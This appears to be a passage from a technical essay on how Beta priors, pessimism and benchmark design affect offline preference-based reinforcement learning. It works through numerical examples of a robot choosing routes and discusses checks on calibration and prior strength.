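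Groups of segments that are never compared with each other are harmless if the groups are equally good on average. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked a simulated annotator to sort segments into ranked lists. With 500 answers, they normally built five lists and never compared segments from different lists. They drew all the segments at random from one log, so no list should be much better than another. A single long list gave higher success rates than five lists on the two tasks they tested, 78 against 67 per cent and 99 against 96 per cent, but the first difference is within the spread between training runs.

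The prior can also determine a ranking when comparisons are plentiful but contradictory. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in eight games out of ten, the likelihood is highest when all three scores are equal, so any ranking among them in the MAP estimate comes from the prior.

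### Rare behaviour that is good

UA-PbRL makes the policy more cautious about behaviour that appears in few comparisons, which helps when rare behaviour is dangerous, as in its test tasks. In Xu and colleagues' introductory example, however, the rarely compared route is shorter and more likely to beat the average trajectory, and the cautious policy takes the longer route instead.

Suppose three of the robot's 400 runs went through a side door that is usually shut, and these runs share one score with a Beta(1, 1) prior. They won all three comparisons, so the score is log 4 = 1.39, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The corridor has 60 wins and 40 losses, which give a score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Under a normal approximation, the door has an 81 per cent probability of being the better route. But a policy that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 subtracts 1.755 standard deviations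 from each score, which leaves −0.58 for the door and 0.04 for the corridor, so it takes the corridor. The door would have needed six straight wins for the policy to choose it.

A wet-floor route with three lucky wins would have the same record. The engineer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the route is a real improvement or a hazard, so the policy treats both alike.

Good behaviour is often rare in practice. Choi and colleagues built their main datasets from the training histories of agents that learned from scratch, and stopped recording when the success rate was around 50 per cent. Successful runs are therefore probably a minority in most of these logs, and penalising rare behaviour would count against them.

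### When caution is worth its cost

In the side-door example, the odds in the door's favour are about 4 to 1, so caution is right if the loss from a bad outcome is more than about four times the gain from a good one. A broken robot would be a large enough loss, though a scratched shelf may not be. An engineer who can collect data could do better by sending the robot through the door a few more times under supervision. With a fixed log, the engineer must either accept the risk or give up the gain.

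The theory of offline learning supports some caution. Ren and Xie prove guarantees for a pessimistic algorithm, which evaluates each policy under an unfavourable estimate that still fits the data. The log only has to cover the behaviour of a good policy, not every policy. The number of trajectories required by the bound depends on the largest ratio between how often the good policy takes an action in some situation and how often the log contains it. If the best policy always uses the side door but only one logged run in 100 does, this ratio is at least 100, and the bound requires at least 100 times as many trajectories as a ratio of 1 would. When the labels are pairwise preferences, the leading term of the bound depends on coverage in the same way.

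A reward model can overestimate the reward of a logged action, so caution about actions outside the log is not enough. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six states. The log contains the best route from the start. Another route joins pieces of two logged trajectories, and the reward model estimates the reward of its last step at 3 instead of the true 2. This error makes the joined route look best. A good estimate of reward uncertainty could prevent the mistake, provided that the reward of the overestimated step is also uncertain.

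A prior centred on zero can also undermine a method that expresses caution through the discount factor. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several value networks and uses a smaller discount factor at steps where the networks disagree most. This lowers the estimated value if rewards are positive, as its theory assumes. For example, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 with a factor of 0.9. With a reward of −1, the values are −100 and −10, so the smaller factor makes the uncertain option look better. A prior centred on zero makes many scores negative, so an engineer who combines the two methods would have to shift the rewards first.

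### Bias from the source

A Beta(α, β) prior with α larger than β starts with a positive score. If the run then loses every comparison with opponents at score 0, its score reaches zero after α − β losses. For Beta(20, 5), which starts at 1.39, this takes 15 losses. Annotators are rarely unanimous, so the real number is usually higher. If they prefer the run with a true probability φ below one half, it takes about

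(α − β) / (1 − 2φ)

comparisons before the score reaches zero.

| Prior | Straight losses | Comparisons if φ = 0.2 | Comparisons if φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Beta(20, 5) | 15 | 25 | 75 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 60 | 100 | 300 |

All four priors start with the same score, so an engineer cannot tell from the scores alone which of them is hard to correct. The number of losses needed to overturn a prior also depends on the opponents. Overturning Beta(20, 5) takes 63 straight losses against strong opponents with a score of 2, because losing to them is unsurprising, but nine against weak opponents with a score of −2.

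It takes 15 losses to bring the score of a segment with a Beta(20, 5) prior down to zero, and few segments have that many comparisons. In UA-PbRL's first grid world, nine tenths of the segments appeared in at most 11, so this prior would have kept nearly every segment's score positive even if the segment had lost every time. If the reward network gives 100 similar segments the same score, and each has this prior, it takes 1,500 losses to bring that score to zero.

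The arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the bias. If demonstrators drove the robot fast out of habit, a prior based on their runs favours speed until enough comparisons contradict it. With successive groups of users, as in the method of Miao and colleagues, the prior can carry over the preferences of earlier groups. If those groups left a Beta(20, 5) prior on the corridor, and a new user prefers the corridor only 20 per cent of the time, that user must answer about 25 questions about it before the model stops favouring it. Zhou and Biyik warn that restricting a reward network to a few directions, as their own method does, may amplify biases or neglect minority preferences.

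Pretrained models have biases and also make plain errors. *PROF* (2025), which uses language models to write reward functions as code, cites several earlier findings that the first attempt is often poor. It therefore ranks the candidates by how often expert runs score higher than logged runs and than copies with added noise. This ranking can detect a badly written reward function without new trials, but it can't detect one that wrongly rewards the experts' habits, because it assumes that expert runs should score higher.

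### Can standard benchmarks detect a better prior?

Policy returns can show that a prior is better only on tasks where the reward affects how well the learned policy performs. Shin and colleagues found that constant rewards often work about as well as true ones, and the table shows some of the D4RL returns that support this finding.

| Dataset | True rewards | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere |
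|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert only | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Traffic merging | 160 | 85 | 86 |

On the first three datasets, no prior could show much benefit, because removing all reward information barely changed the result. Shin and colleagues explain that when all rewards are zero, the algorithm used here imitates the logged behavior, which is enough if that behavior is good. Rewards mattered when the data were random or came from many tasks.

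They measured how much of the gap between a random policy and the true-reward policy was lost with uninformative rewards, and kept datasets with a loss of at least 20 per cent. The two HalfCheetah datasets on which Xu and colleagues tested UA-PbRL with human labels had losses of 5 and 11 per cent. UA-PbRL uses a different algorithm and adds penalties to the evaluation, so these figures may not apply to it exactly.

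Imitation doesn't explain every case. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that policies trained on zero, random or even negated rewards often did much better than the logged behaviour. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. They attribute the result to a property of the algorithms combined with a property of the data.

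Pessimistic algorithms assign low values to anything that leads out of the log, so the agent learns to stay within it for as long as possible. Li and colleagues prove that such an algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to never leaving the log. The way many logs are recorded makes staying inside them good behaviour. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must move forward without falling, and a run ends when it falls. The longest runs are therefore the best, and an agent that tries to avoid the end of the data learns to stay upright whatever the reward.

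The effect disappears without this bias in the data. All HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, and training with wrong rewards there usually produced policies no better than the logged behaviour. Policies trained with wrong rewards also generally fell short on the varied replay data for Hopper and Walker, where there are many ways to stay within the logged data.

Li and colleagues propose a score for the bias of a dataset:

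J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

Here J* is the estimated best return, and the other three are the true returns of policies trained on wrong rewards. If the best return is 100, the score is 5 when the worst of the three is 80 and 1.1 when it is 10. In the second case, the reward has a real effect. They also caution that the bias can work against the user, in which case even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

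Newer benchmarks mostly address this problem. Choi and colleagues tested their datasets with the same wrong rewards. On a task where a robot arm closes a box, the success rate was 93 per cent with true rewards and below 1 per cent with zero, random or negated ones. On drawer opening, it was 100 per cent with true rewards and still 26 per cent with zero rewards. *CLARIFY* (2025) and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both use these datasets because good performance on them requires informative rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses low-quality logs on which earlier offline preference methods fail to learn effective policies.

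The choice of task doesn't guarantee that performance will be sensitive to the reward. Li and colleagues also used Meta-World, but they recorded their data from a scripted expert and noisy copies of it. Two of their algorithms, trained on this data with wrong rewards, generally did about as well as imitating the data did.

A somewhat better prior may not improve a policy, even on tasks where a useless reward makes it worse. Zhou and Biyik included true and zero rewards as references, and on most of their 12 tasks the true reward gave the best performance and the zero reward the worst. The reward therefore mattered, yet reward models with clearly different predictive accuracy led to similar policies. Even the true reward doesn't always give the best policy. On one of Choi and colleagues' button-pressing tasks, the success rate was 79 per cent with rewards learned from preferences and 56 per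 cent with the true rewards.

Random variation between training runs makes small improvements hard to detect. On the box task with 500 answers, Choi and colleagues' method succeeded 52 per cent of the time, with a spread of 18 points over six runs. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, the success rates of two priors with six runs each would have to differ by about 20 points to be two standard errors apart. Detecting a 5-point difference by the same standard would take about 110 runs for each prior.

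The labels in these datasets are also a poor test of uncertainty. A program marks two segments as equal if their true rewards differ by less than 12.5, and otherwise always picks the better one. A real annotator might choose the better segment 80 per cent of the time, and a good prior should reflect that. With these labels, the correct probability is always 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so a prior that discourages confident predictions can look worse than one that doesn't.

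### Checks on a prior

An engineer can test a prior more directly by measuring the probability that the reward model assigns to the outcomes of comparisons held out of training. These comparisons should involve runs that are absent from the training pairs, or the test will reveal little about rarely compared runs. The test also needs many comparisons. Suppose one prior leads to a prediction of 70 per cent and another to 80 per cent, and the second is right. The average difference in log-likelihood is 0.026 per comparison, and it takes about 280 comparisons for this difference to reach two standard errors. The engineer should report the result for rare runs separately, because common runs dominate the average.

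A calibration curve shows whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The program groups predictions into bins, such as 70 to 80 per cent, and plots how often the predicted winner won in each. The order of the segments in each pair must not depend on which one was preferred. If the program always lists the winner first and records how often the first segment won, the observed frequency is 100 per cent in every bin, and the most overconfident model looks best. Calibration should also be read together with the likelihood, because a model that predicts 50 per cent for every randomly ordered pair is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which segment is preferred.

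Varying the prior's strength shows which conclusions depend on it. Suppose a run with a Beta(20, 5) prior has lost ten comparisons with average opponents. Its score is 0.29, but halving α and β gives −0.22 and doubling them gives 0.69. The sign depends on how many fictitious comparisons the engineer allows, so the policy shouldn't rely on this run unless something else supports the choice. If the policy takes the same route at every plausible strength, the exact strength matters less.

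Another useful measure is how far one more comparison would move the posterior. One loss to an average opponent lowers a new run's score by 0.69 under Beta(1, 1) but by only 0.18 under Beta(20, 5). For a run with a Beta(20, 5) prior and three real comparisons, the prior supplies 89 per cent of the total count.

The same measurement can reveal logs that annotators never compared with each other. Held-out comparisons from the same dataset cannot, because they also contain no pairs across the logs. In the example with 100 runs per log, the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.21, but the same approximation gives 0.20 before any comparisons, so the model has learned nothing about the gap from them. The engineer can confirm this by moving one log's prior up or down by 2 and checking that its scores move with it. If the policy then switches from one robot's behaviour to the other's, its choice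 between them depends on an assumption about the logs.
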